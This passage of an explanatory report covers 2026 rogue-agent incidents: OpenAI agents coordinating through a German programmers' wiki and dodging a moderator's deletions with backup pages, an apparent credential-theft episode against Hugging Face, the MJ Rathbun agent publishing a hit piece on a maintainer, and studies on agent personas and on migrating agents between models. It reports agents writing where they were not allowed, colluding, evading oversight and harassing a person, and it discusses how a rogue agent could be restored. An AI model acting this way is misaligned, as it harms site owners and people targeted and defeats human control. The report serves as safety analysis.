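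Derivative models are harder to track than copies. OpenAI does not define the term, but it would normally cover a model made by training an existing checkpoint further, and perhaps one trained to imitate another model's outputs (distillation). An exact copy has the same numbers as the original, so a program can find it by comparing files. Further training can change nearly all the numbers, and a distilled model may never have contained any of them and can even be a different size. To find such models, a company needs records of which model came from which.

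Internal Model 1 had probably learned some of its habits while the first message board existed, and a derivative trained from it could keep them, lose them or acquire worse ones. OpenAI stopped the derivatives without publishing any test of whether they behaved like their parent. That was a sensible precaution, because testing each one would have meant running it. The company has since said that it will extend its alignment evaluations to internal models that serve as teachers for distillation, presumably because a student model can learn bad habits along with skills.

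The weights survived the clean-up. OpenAI kept the checkpoints in restricted storage and began "rekeying" them, which presumably means encrypting them under new keys. It also left open the possibility of running models again, one workload at a time and under tighter controls. If OpenAI restarted Internal Model 1, the model would have the same weights but none of the access it had in July, provided that the other clean-up steps had worked.

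### When a stranger has the weights

Each step in the quarantine relied on OpenAI's control over its own files. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that developers of open models largely lack this control. New encryption keys protect the files a company still holds, but not copies that someone has already downloaded and decrypted. Stopping the company's own derivatives also doesn't prevent outsiders from training new ones.

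OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon be about as capable as the models in this incident. If an agent on such a model did the same thing, the last four rows of the table would no longer apply, and the remaining steps would be split among several parties. In July one company owned the store, the test machines and the weights, so a single team could deal with all three. Against a stranger's agent, each victim would have to close accounts and replace keys on its own systems, and a hosting company might have to switch off the machine. If the stranger ran everything at home, neither the victims nor a hosting company could reach the disk that held the notes, so the victims' main defense would be to replace the keys.

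Hugging Face had already done some of this before it knew who was attacking it. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. It had not needed to know which model the attackers ran on or where the weights were.

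## Agents that kept their notes on a public German wiki

OpenAI owned the package store where agents left their keys and notes, so it could wipe the server. Between May and early July 2026, another group of agents kept notes on DseWiki (DeutschesSoftwareEntwicklerWiki), which OpenAI did not own. The site is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that visitors had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. Each agent ran for about an hour, but many of the notes outlasted the agents that wrote them.

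Most of what outsiders know comes from collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, published the report with three co-authors on September 4. The researchers could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not the agents' reasoning, which stays inside OpenAI. About half of the agents used names that pointed to OpenAI. On September 5, the company confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The researchers think these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

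### Why agents posted before they answered

OpenAI had given the agents timed research tasks, usually a series of five questions on subjects such as US wages. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited 43 minutes, and then had about a minute for each new question, which it did not know in advance. The agents could read websites but were not supposed to write to them. A quirk in DseWiki's old software let them write to the wiki anyway.

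An agent that learned the next question during the wait had time to look up the answer, so a list of the questions other agents had received was very useful. One agent posted the US states in its own series and asked any agent further ahead to add the later ones.

Sessions ended soon after the last answer. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an analysis of the posts by the technology company noze, quotes an agent's warning that the "session dies after answer". The agent advised others to post their result on the wiki before answering. A post made that late could not help the agent that wrote it, only agents that were still working on the same questions or that OpenAI had not yet started.

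It is unclear why the agents posted their notes. According to noze, similar models facing the same problem tend to do the same thing, much as strangers who cannot talk will pick the same obvious meeting place, so there is no need to assume the agents wanted to help. Reinforcement learning may also have strengthened the habit of posting, as it may have done with the message board inside OpenAI, but the researchers do not know whether OpenAI was training these agents or testing them.

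The answer bears on where the agents stored the wiki's address. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training may have put the choice of wiki into the model's weights, so that new agents had that information from the start. OpenAI has not confirmed this. A simpler possibility is that a model may be able to work out what kind of site to try without having used it before. The researchers' own search supports this. When they asked Kimi K3, another company's model, where agents might be able to leave messages, it suggested early wikis. When they asked for examples, it named the software from which DseWiki's descends.

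### Why the counts differ

The researchers report about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. On the same day, Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, but their figure covers only DseWiki, while the 18,000 covers all the wikis in the researchers' data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts DseWiki's share at roughly 17,000, which is consistent with both figures. Some outlets assigned all 18,000 posts to DseWiki, as Chris (2026) did in *KI-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*.

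The published dataset is smaller still, with 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026). The remaining gap may exist because the counts treat deleted pages differently. The researchers had to rebuild those pages from the wiki's edit history, which omits edits of 64 characters or fewer. Some pages are also lost for good, so even the highest total is probably too low.

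### The moderator's clean-up

The agents first posted successfully on DseWiki on May 24. At first they posted lists of useful links, which a moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2. The researchers found agent edits on 26 of the 30 days up to June 22, so the clean-up could have interrupted the posting for at most four days. On June 16 activity jumped, and agents began to address one another directly. Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week that followed, roughly three quarters of the total.

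During that week a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. On June 19 an agent noticed the pattern and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ, so that the moderator would reach it last. It also left a notice telling other agents where to find the backup if the original was deleted.

A moderator who keeps going will eventually reach Z, so the trick only delayed deletion, but agents with about an hour to live did not need a long delay. Making a copy also took far less work than cleaning up. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reports that the site's operator had spent hours on the cleanup, according to Helmut Leitner, who provides DseWiki's hosting space and software.

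Deleting a page did not destroy its text either, because the wiki kept old versions in its edit history. There are now more copies of the notes than there were in June, because the researchers have since put the rebuilt pages online, with personal information removed, and Willison has turned their data into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can download.

### What stopped the posting

| Date | What people did | What the agents did next |
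|---|---|---|
| June 2 | A moderator cleaned up the first posts | Kept posting, and posted far more from June 16 |
| Around June 19 | A moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order | Made backup copies and kept posting |
| June 21–22 | People at OpenAI apparently found the wiki, and the company probably stopped the runs | Stopped posting on June 22 |
| June 26 | Visitors from 33 OpenAI-related addresses looked at the wiki | Posted again on July 1 and 2, on a different topic |
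| No date given | Somebody restricted writing on DseWiki | Unknown |

The case for a shutdown by OpenAI rests mainly on timing. Internet addresses related to the company first appear in the wiki's visitor records on June 21, and agent activity collapsed a day later. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this sequence as the researchers do. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI has not said what it knew or when. Reuters' unnamed sources said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which suggests a date later than June. The people who visited the wiki in June may not have been the officials the sources meant.

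Alternatively, the batch of tasks may have finished, or the restriction on writing, which Chris mentions without a date, may have taken effect on June 22. The restriction is a weaker explanation because agents were editing again on July 1, and they had already tried several sites and could have moved to another. Most of the other sites that volunteers have since found hold only a handful of posts, so there is no sign that the June traffic moved elsewhere.

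Deleting the notes did not end the agents' activity, since the busiest week came after the first clean-up and overlapped with the second. Stopping the runs most likely ended it, and would have done so even if nobody had deleted a page.

The drop to zero applies only to the wikis in the researchers' data. One of the researchers, Cormac Slade Byrd, describes signs of agent activity before and after the period their report covered in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026).

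It is harder to explain why agents returned on July 1 and 2. People at OpenAI had very probably seen the wiki by then, but agents were still able to use it. The change of topic suggests that they had a new task. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these agents read the earlier pages or why they stopped after two days.

### What the notes could do without the agents

After June 22, the remaining pages still held answers, links, question lists and methods for getting around restrictions. These were a large part of what the agents had learned, and they survived even though every instance that had written them was gone.

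The notes had no goals, however. Some contained requests, such as the one for the later states in a series, but a request like that matters only to an agent with the same questions to answer, and each agent got its questions from OpenAI. The notes also could not run themselves, because a wiki page cannot start a model or pay for a computer. OpenAI started each agent with a harness, a task and access to the web. The notes affected events only while somebody kept starting agents that would read them.

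Some notes also stay useful longer than others. The answers become useless once OpenAI changes the questions. A method for getting around a restriction works until somebody fixes the weakness it exploits, and an agent with a quite different task could use it too.

The imagined agent's notes would be more dangerous to leave behind, because an accomplice could use them to carry on its work. Loading the DseWiki pages into a new instance would produce an agent unusually well informed about American wages, but it would not restore any particular earlier agent, because thousands of agents wrote the pages and none kept a separate history there.

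### The search for other sites

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was finding sites it had not mentioned. He had given the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon had listed at least 14 sites. Nobody has independently confirmed much of what the volunteers found, and they have not traced most of the sites to any company.

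Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups on September 9. One had counted 18 new sites, Von Arx's group had counted 23, and every investigator or group that Reuters spoke to put the number above ten. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx said. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up, hobbyists' pages and services for storing text.

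Some of the traces were in places few people would think of as an agent's memory. Nolan reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests left the agents' database queries, and one user's access key, in a publicly readable log that would have remained even if every wiki had been cleaned up.

On September 23, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, reported traces of AI agent activity on a web security service going back to at least March 6, more than two months before the first post on DseWiki. They link at least some of this activity to the agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis and attacked a note-taking tool that it hosts.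 Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation discovered this itself, without being told by OpenAI.

In many of these searches, investigators looked for text, names or questions that matched posts they already knew about. That works well for finding thousands of agents with similar names and tasks, but it would miss an agent that used an ordinary name, worked on something else or encrypted its notes. A site that keeps no old versions may also have lost the evidence, even if a copy of the notes survives somewhere else.

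OpenAI could search more thoroughly than any volunteer. Willison infers from one of the posts that the agents' web traffic went through a server that OpenAI controlled. If the company kept complete logs of that traffic, it could list the sites that the agents contacted and check each one. OpenAI told Reuters that it was reviewing agent activity more broadly. But deleting any notes it found would be up to each site's owner, and Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said in September that OpenAI had not been in touch.

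Anyone certifying that an agent's state is gone can therefore vouch only for the places they have searched. If the agent ran on a stranger's computer, they probably would not have the traffic logs either. It is more realistic to certify that leftover notes would be of little use, which means checking that the known instances have stopped, that the issuers have canceled every credential the agent could have written down, and that somebody has fixed the weaknesses it found. An accomplice who found the imagined agent's contacts and plans could still use them.

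## The MJ Rathbun agent and tests of agents defined by a text file

MJ Rathbun had a name, a blog and a persona file, whereas none of the agents that wrote on DseWiki had a lasting character. In February 2026 it published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Its operator ran it on OpenClaw and kept switching it between models from several companies, so it had no single set of weights. If its character lasted from one model to the next, the persona file probably preserved it.

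### A rejected code change

MJ Rathbun had offered matplotlib a small performance improvement through its account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quoted the agent's closing advice, "Judge the code, not the coder", and noted that it later posted an apology but seemed to carry on in other projects.

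The operator then came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account, reproduces much of the operator's statement. The agent had its own accounts and a sandboxed virtual machine. The operator had it set recurring reminders to look for projects, fix bugs, answer comments and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent it short messages, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported that people disliked the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator let it run for six days after the post appeared.

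The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It calls the agent "a scientific programming God!" and tells it to hold strong opinions, push back when it is right and champion free speech. It forbids being an asshole or leaking private matters, then calls everything else "fair game". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default file from an OpenClaw version released about two months later. MJ Rathbun's file lacks that default's instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. Shambaugh points out that it also contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

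It is unclear who wrote the combative lines about not standing down and free speech. The file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator does not know when those lines were added. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some of the file and the agent added to it. If so, the file is partly a record of the agent's experience, like its memory. The published version may differ from the one the agent had loaded on the day of the attack.

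The file explains the attack only if the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh gives that a 75% probability, citing 59 hours of continuous activity and posts that appeared too fast for a person to have written them. He sees a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He has no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub.

### What a stranger could rebuild

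According to its GitHub profile, the agent would stop all activity indefinitely. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The deletion did not affect the weights, because the companies that made the models still had them.

A stranger could rebuild much of MJ Rathbun in an afternoon with any current model. The persona file and OpenClaw are both public. The agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, listed a repository for its website and its own copies of several scientific packages, and its comments on other projects show how it wrote. The stranger could also do without OpenClaw, since Nous Research offers a tool that imports the persona file and memory into its own harness, Hermes.

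The new agent could not post as crabby-rathbun, however, because it would lack the credentials. It would also lack the old agent's private memory, including any unpublished notes about projects and people. Even a backup of the agent's folder might not restore all of that memory, because current versions of OpenClaw keep transcripts and standing intentions in a database outside the folder. The operator had a copy of the persona file to publish and may have kept more.

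In the MIT experiment described in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents on identical copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each. All ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and started with the same persona file, which described a curious and easily bored explorer, but their histories diverged. One spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground and never recorded the jumping technique that let the other twelve climb. When the researchers later deleted a technique from an agent's memory file, the agent did worse at the task that needed it. Deleting a false belief improved an agent's performance. A rebuilt MJ Rathbun would likewise start without whatever its predecessor had learned, including any false beliefs.

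The operator's choices are missing too. In his account, Shambaugh does not name the models or establish which one wrote the attack. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if asked through their websites. A stranger who loaded the same file into a different model might get an agent that answers a rejection politely. Whatever the model, the stranger might also stop the attack by reading each post before it went out.

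The result would be a re-creation, and how closely it resembled the original would depend largely on how much of the character was in the file. Two studies of other agents tested this by adding and removing the text that defined them.

### The "Paul" experiments

Also in February 2026, an agent called Paul answered an ordinary greeting from its user as though it were meant for someone else. It spoke of Paul in the third person and denied that it could message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customized OpenClaw harness. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) recovered the session and the software and tried to reproduce the failure.

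He first suspected the "heartbeat", an automatic message that wakes an agent at intervals to check for work. A run of these messages had come just before the failure, and he thought they might have crowded out the persona. But the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona in place, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

The cause was in the harness, which put the persona into the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one test the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 messages of the earlier conversation remained. The fault let Fraile Navarro remove the description of Paul while keeping the conversation in which the model had spoken as Paul.

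He ran the main experiment on the same version of the model. Each session had one to fifteen heartbeats, followed by a message from a person. He counted a failure if the agent treated Paul as somebody else, did not recognize that a person was writing to it, or included the stock reply meant for heartbeats.

| Persona in the system prompt | Before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | No failures in 20 sessions |
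| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | Failures in 37 of 40 sessions |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person in which the persona was prominent | Agent never treated Paul as somebody else in 20 sessions |
| Present, removed, then restored | An earlier turn without the persona | Agent spoke as Paul again in 5 of 5 conversations |

All ten sessions with a single heartbeat and no persona failed, and adding more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate. A conversation with a person protected the persona, at least for the next message. But these conversations differed from heartbeats in both content and sender, so it is unclear which mattered.

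The restoration test covered only five conversations, but it is directly relevant. In each one, the model treated Paul as a third party while the persona text was missing from the system prompt and spoke as Paul once the text was restored. Only that text changed, while the weights stayed the same and the earlier messages remained in the conversation.

Without that text, the agent could still remember having been Paul and describe what Paul had said and done, because Paul's earlier messages were still in the model's context. But those messages did not determine whether the model would continue as Paul. The rest of the system prompt described the harness's own assistant, and training had given the model a default identity, Claude, so the model could treat Paul's messages as somebody else's. One agent described the exchange as a conversation between the user and Paul and concluded that it was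 "not for me". Fraile Navarro calls this the difference between an identity that a model represents and one that it enacts.

The change was often hard to see. When the user objected, as the real user had, the agent went back to normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" One of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona throughout. These counts use a coding scheme he revised after his coders disagreed. The original scheme gave similar counts, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, the user's message did not mention Paul's name. All ten agents behaved normally but called themselves Claude when asked.

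Somebody who recovered a rogue agent's transcripts but not its persona file could similarly end up with an agent that knows the old one's business and holds a normal conversation but speaks as the model's default assistant. It is unclear whether the new agent would also drop the old one's aims, because most of these tests measured what the agent called itself, and an agent that calls itself Claude may still finish Paul's work. Some agents did stop replying to the user, because they took the messages to be for Paul. Fraile Navarro tested one model in one type of deployment, with heartbeats in quick succession instead of spread over days.

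### The "Ada" study

Ada's whole identity is in text that the harness supplies, so Ada should be a good case for finding out which parts of such a text matter. For *Measuring What Persists*, Andrew Tanner asked Claude Sonnet seven questions with and without the Card, Ada's identity document of about 4,200 tokens, and collected 50 answers to each question in each condition. In an earlier blind scoring, answers with the Card averaged 4.67 out of 5, and answers in a control condition scored 2.17 points lower.

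To measure how far the Card changed the answers, Tanner compared how they began. If $P$ and $Q$ are the frequencies of each opening with and without the Card, and $M$ is their average, the distance between them is

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}.$$

It is 0 when the frequencies match and $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 0.83, when the two sets of answers share no opening. It reached that maximum for a request for a status update on Ada's research and for a question about its most uncertain belief. It was 0.42 for a question about whether Ada really cared about the work, and 0.28 for a challenge to prove that Ada had any lasting identity. Tanner's explanation is that training has already given the model firm habits for talking about its own nature, which the Card can only shift, while on other subjects the Card supplies what the model lacks.

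The explanation is plausible, but the lowest figure cannot be right as it stands. With the Card, 78% of answers to the challenge began with "I", and without it 94% began with "This". Those shares alone imply a distance of at least 0.55. The status update is also an easy test, because a model without the Card has no research to report. In a larger sample, all 200 updates from the model without the Card began the same way, while the model with it used 55 different openings.

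The study does not establish which parts of the Card kept Ada's behavior stable. Every comparison used the whole Card or none of it, so the effects of the eleven values, the six sample replies and the identity statement cannot be separated. The harness inserts the identity statement near the end of the text at every call, which is meant to maintain its influence in long sessions, but Tanner did not test it separately. One small clue is that 94% of the status updates began with "\*sets", the start of a stage direction. This looks more like imitation of a sample reply than the effect of a stated value. Checking this would require running Ada without the sample replies, and then without each of the other parts in turn.

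There is less evidence that the Card's effect lasts. Tanner at first found that it weakened in very long contexts, then traced at least part of the result to filler text that repeated the same passage. With varied filler, his measurements did not change up to 150,000 tokens. But those measurements compared Ada's answers to different questions, and these answers were already as far apart as possible without the Card, so the measurements could have stayed the same even if the Card had stopped working.

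In a further preliminary test, Tanner inserted ten turns of pressure to be agreeable, and Ada's usual way of answering disappeared. Reinserting the Card once did not restore it. Paul's persona had returned in all five attempts, but Paul's earlier conversation contained no such pressure. Tanner had no control to show whether any single message could have reversed the effect of ten turns. A stranger with a persona file would probably avoid this problem by starting a fresh session, but somebody who reloaded a long, hostile transcript might not.

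Tanner designed Ada, graded some of its answers and credits Ada as a contributor to the research. He tested one agent on one model and collected most of the data on a single day.

### The same file on different weights

Both studies used Claude models with harmless personas and left the weights unchanged. They can show that a text changes how a given model behaves, but not how much of the behavior comes from the model. People who think a model's dispositions come mainly from training would expect a persona to change the model's manner but not most of its judgment.

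There is some evidence for this. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that run on the same model and differ only in persona. Two of them sounded quite different but gave much the same advice about a friend's weak novel. Asked about a coworker who took credit for the user's work, they suggested nearly identical wording. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with no persona file and a shorter system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of what they did on the island, so the curiosity described in the file may already have been in the model.

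*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) describes the experiment closest to MJ Rathbun's situation. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated personas from Moltbook among five open-weight models in 214 simulated social networks. From an agent's choice of words, a classifier could identify its model 92% of the time and its persona 33% of the time. Because there were far more personas than models, the persona result was 14 times the rate expected from guessing, while the model result was less than five times that rate. The model also affected how others responded. The same persona drew 11.5 comments per post on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Mistral's Magistral Small. In networks with four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 5.6%.

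Wilson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with thirteen OpenClaw agents on the real Moltbook. Over about a week and some 400 sessions each, agents that differed only in their persona file averaged from 9 to 261 words per post or comment. When only the model differed, the range was 92 to 216. But the researchers had told the tersest agent to speak rarely, and any model that follows instructions would have done so. On another measure, the model mattered at least as much as the persona file. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 never left Moltbook's general forum, while those on other models joined five to eight communities. Because there was only one agent per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

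These results conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on how different the chosen files and models were. The file will seem more influential when the personas tested are extreme, as will the weights when the models are very different. Neither approach gives a fixed share of an agent's character that comes from text. The text also depends on the weights, since a persona file has no effect unless the model has learned to take on a persona.

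An agent's situation may affect its behavior more than its persona does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), the story around a task explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as their persona did. But within a single story, changing the persona could move an agent's success rate from 0% to 100%. The combative lines in MJ Rathbun's text file may have had little effect until somebody rejected the agent's code.

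Training can also produce a habit that nobody wrote into a persona. OpenAI's test agents, for example, rebuilt their message board without the old notes. To find out where MJ Rathbun's hostility came from, a researcher could give its file to several models, with and without the combative lines, reject their code and count the attacks. None of these studies ran that test. They also leave open whether a persona that calls for serious harm would persist as well as Paul's did, since a model trained to refuse might drop it but a copy with its safeguards removed might keep it.

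## The Enoch agent, which changed models and computers

If a persona file kept MJ Rathbun recognizable from one model to the next, the model may be a replaceable part of an agent. Zhenyu Zhao and Roy Zhao built a formal definition of an agent around this possibility in their September 2026 study of Enoch, open-source software for long-lived agents. They then moved Enoch agents between models and computers and checked what survived.

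### What counts as the agent

They write the persistent agent at time $t$ as

$$P_t=(I_t,M_t,B_t).$$

$I$ is the agent's identity, which Enoch keeps in a file with the agent's name, relationships and values. $M$ is its private memory, including records of unfinished work. $B$ is its "body", the software the agent runs on (code, prompts, tools and policies), with a number for each revision. Many agents can share one body, so copying the body alone does not copy an agent.

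The components that run the agent are replaceable and form a separate group, $E_t=(R_t,H_t,D_t)$, where $R$ is the reasoner (normally a language model), $H$ is the harness and $D$ is the host computer. The chat accounts and other channels through which people reach the agent form a third group, $S_t$. If every chat account were lost, the agent would still exist, but nobody could chat with it.

Zhao and Zhao use "harness" more narrowly than usual, to mean only the general-purpose program that calls the model and runs its tools, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. They count the agent's own software as part of its body. If the imagined agent had written tools for itself during its three months on the rented server, those tools would be part of $B$, and wiping the server would destroy part of the agent.

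$P$ can change over time. Memory grows, and an owner may approve new code or a revised identity file. Zhao and Zhao require only that each version descend traceably from the one before. For a move that changes nothing except the model, computer or chat channel, the rule is stricter:

$$v_I(t+1)=v_I(t),\qquad v_M(t)\preceq v_M(t+1),\qquad v_B(t+1)=v_B(t).$$

Here $v$ is a version and $\preceq$ means "is continued by". The identity and the code stay the same, and the memory can grow but cannot start over.

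### Restarting, migrating, replicating and forking

| Operation | What happens | Is it still the same agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The program stops and starts again in the same place | Yes |
| Migration | The model, harness, computer or chat channel changes | Yes, once the checks have passed |
| Replication | Several copies of one saved version run at once | The copies share a past, but only one may act as the agent unless the owner has set rules for several |
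| Fork | Somebody sets up an independently governed agent from the old one's material | No, it has a new identity and its own private memory |

No one can tell a replica from a fork by the files alone, because the same copied folder could become either, depending on what the person in charge decides it is for.

A migration has six steps:

1. **Stop the old copy.** It takes no new work and finishes or cancels what it is doing. The software raises a counter that records which copy is in charge, and refuses any process that still has the old number.
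2. **Save.** The software records the identity, the code revision, the memory and the pending work. Passwords can stay behind, with only a reference to them in the saved package.
3. **Check.** Before changing anything on the new computer, the software confirms that the files are intact and that the new setup can do what the pending work requires.
4. **Connect.** The new copy gets its own model, harness, accounts and credentials.
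5. **Load.** The software installs the identity and memory and opens a fresh session with the model.
6. **Verify and resume.** The new copy passes its health checks and takes a higher number on the counter. It also settles any action with an unclear outcome, such as a message that may or may not have gone out, then continues the old tasks.

The old conversation does not carry over automatically. Zhao and Zhao treat a transcript as raw evidence, and the agent keeps only the facts and commitments it has saved to memory. They also load the identity separately from the names of the model, the harness and the chat account, because a fresh session may otherwise give one of those names when asked who it is. Paul similarly called itself Claude when its persona text went missing.

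### What happened when they moved it

The Enoch agent already had a real history when Zhao and Zhao began moving it. It ran on a laptop with Codex, and people reached it through Slack. The researchers moved it to a desktop computer and back, then replaced Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5, and finally replaced Slack with Telegram. The recorded identity, the memory, the code revision and the numbers of 22 old tasks survived. Twelve replies after the switch were labeled with the Claude model, so the agent had very probably changed to another company's weights. But the model and harness changed together, and the agent had no unfinished task at the time. The underlying records are private, so outsiders have only the researchers' summary.

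A separate test covered unfinished work. On a laptop, a model tidied four records. The software paused the task and moved it to a desktop, where it resumed and produced the correct total, 56. This agent's long-term memory was empty, and both halves of the task used the same model.

In the most controlled test, agents moved from Codex to Muse and back. Muse is another agent service, and Zhao and Zhao do not know which model it used. Each trip started with a new identity, three numbers, a multiplier and a marker for the agent to remember. On Codex, the agent repeated its identity and the marker and added the numbers. On Muse, it multiplied the sum and saved a second marker. After returning to a fresh copy on Codex, it had to recall both markers and the result. Five controls did matching sums without leaving Codex. The five round trips and five controls all succeeded on the first attempt.

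In another run, Zhao and Zhao killed the Muse process while it waited for an answer. A second process completed the task from the saved state, and the software rejected a reply that carried the first process's number.

All five attempts succeeded, but an agent that succeeded only 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time, since $0.55^5\approx0.05$. Zhao and Zhao don't estimate reliability, and a person had to relay the requests to Muse. The task also succeeded in the controls, which didn't involve a move. Because nothing failed in either group, the results can't show whether moving makes failure more likely.

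Zhao and Zhao call their finding mechanical continuity, meaning that the right files arrived and the right task continued. They do not claim that the agent behaved the same on Claude as on GPT. They point out that an authorized successor may behave differently, and that an unauthorized copy may answer every question about its identity correctly. None of their tests compared how the agent reacted to something like a rejected code change before and after the switch. Roytburg and Ippolito's results suggest that a change of model could matter a good deal.

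The tests also can't show that the definition is right. Someone who thinks the model is the agent could accept every result and conclude that Claude had taken over another agent's files.

### The imagined agent without its files, and with them

Zhao and Zhao's definition implies that the imagined agent is gone if only the public model survives. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes today's agents as interchangeable copies of a base model, and holds that an agent becomes an individual through the experience it accumulates. A new instance running on the old weights would lack that experience, so it would be another interchangeable copy.

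An accomplice with a backup of $P$ can restore the agent without its old weights. Even if a government managed to delete every copy of the model, the accomplice could load the backup into a different one. So under this definition, the weights are neither sufficient nor necessary to restore the agent.

The definition is unclear when only part of $P$ survives. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) treats the identity file and the memory log as separate "anchors". In Menon's view, an agent that loses its memory keeps its identity, and one that loses its identity file keeps memories that could help somebody reconstruct it. Menon leaves open how independent the two anchors are. Testing this would take experiments that remove one at a time. Fraile Navarro's tests on Paul came close to half of such an experiment, because they removed the persona but kept the conversation.

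Menon also proposes a different test of continuity, based on behavior. If $\mathcal{B}(A,t)$ is the probability of each response that agent $A$ could give to an input at time $t$, the agent at two times is continuous when

$$D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(A,t)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(A,t')\big)<\epsilon,$$

meaning that the two sets of probabilities differ by less than a chosen threshold. This can reverse Zhao and Zhao's verdicts. Enoch's switch to Claude might fail Menon's test with every file intact, because a different model words its answers differently. A stranger's re-creation of the imagined agent, with the same weights and a similar persona file, might pass as long as nobody asked about its contacts or unfinished work.

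### Two copies of one backup

If the accomplice starts the backup on two servers, both copies have the same name, memories and tasks, so both may answer the same email or pay the same bill. Their files can't be used to determine which copy should act, so Zhao and Zhao leave the decision to the people responsible for the agent, who promote one copy and keep the others locked.

Enoch can enforce that decision within a single installation, where a process with an old counter number cannot act. The protection is weaker between computers. The saved package specifies that the new copy should start from a higher number than the old one had, but the two computers share no lock and neither checks whether the other is running, so keeping only one copy active depends on people following the procedure.

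A hostile person who holds a copy can remove the counter check from software that runs on their own machine. Slack and Telegram do not check Enoch's counter, so they accept a valid token from any copy, and the imagined agent's email provider would do the same. Zhao and Zhao therefore exclude a malicious copy with working credentials from their system's guarantees. To block such a copy, the service could revoke the token or check with an outside authority before accepting a request.

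The excluded case matters most for a rogue agent. It also makes the definition awkward to apply, because Zhao and Zhao require authority as well as surviving files for a valid continuation. An accomplice who restored the imagined agent against its owner's wishes would have all of $P$ but no authority. The restored copy would know everyone the old agent knew, but under their definition it would not be the agent's legitimate continuation.

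Lawyers face the same problem after an AI causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that before anyone can be held accountable for the harm, the law must establish which AI caused it. That is hard when agents can copy, split and merge, and when one apparent agent may be several instances on different models.

### Philosophers on what the individual is

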